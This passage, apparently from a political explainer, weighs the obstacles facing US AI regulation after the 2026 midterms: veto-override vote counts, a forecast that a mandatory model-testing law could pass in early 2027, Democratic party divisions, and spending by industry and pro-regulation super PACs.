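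Trump's veto is a much higher barrier. Overriding it requires two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats would need 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives to join them, or slightly fewer if Democrats won the undecided seats.

Hashim thought Trump might sign a strong bill. He argued that the president hates losing, that the defeat could discredit the advisers behind his AI policy, and that companies preparing for a possible Democratic president would soften their opposition. He predicted that a law requiring testing and approval for the most powerful models would pass in the first few months of 2027. The forecast is bold because Trump was calling warnings about AI a hoax in September, and Hashim himself wrote that with Trump "nothing is certain".

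Democrats also have to agree among themselves. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expected the pressure to deliver results to divide the party, because very different kinds of Democrats had won. For each Democratic senator who won't support a bill, it needs one more Republican vote. The party may not yet have a plan on jobs. Asked how policymakers could respond to workers' fears, Mamo said he didn't think "we have a robust policy response set of answers yet".

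Industry money looked like the largest obstacle when Leading the Future launched in August 2025. This super PAC, a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, started with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October it was reporting no new donations for the quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Gage counts $27.9 million in midterm spending by industry-side super PACs up to November 6, and $44.4 million by groups that want tighter rules.

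Two of the pro-regulation groups tried to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. Because it was a landslide year, the losses don't prove that the groups' spending worked, but they may still make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's spending. Once a bill is likely to pass, companies can still influence it by lobbying over its details. Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, summed up some AI leaders' message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really."

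These obstacles affect some policies more than others. Even the disputed KIDS Act won a two-thirds majority in the House, so a children's bill that both chambers could agree on might have enough votes to override a veto. Neither chamber has yet passed a mandatory testing law.
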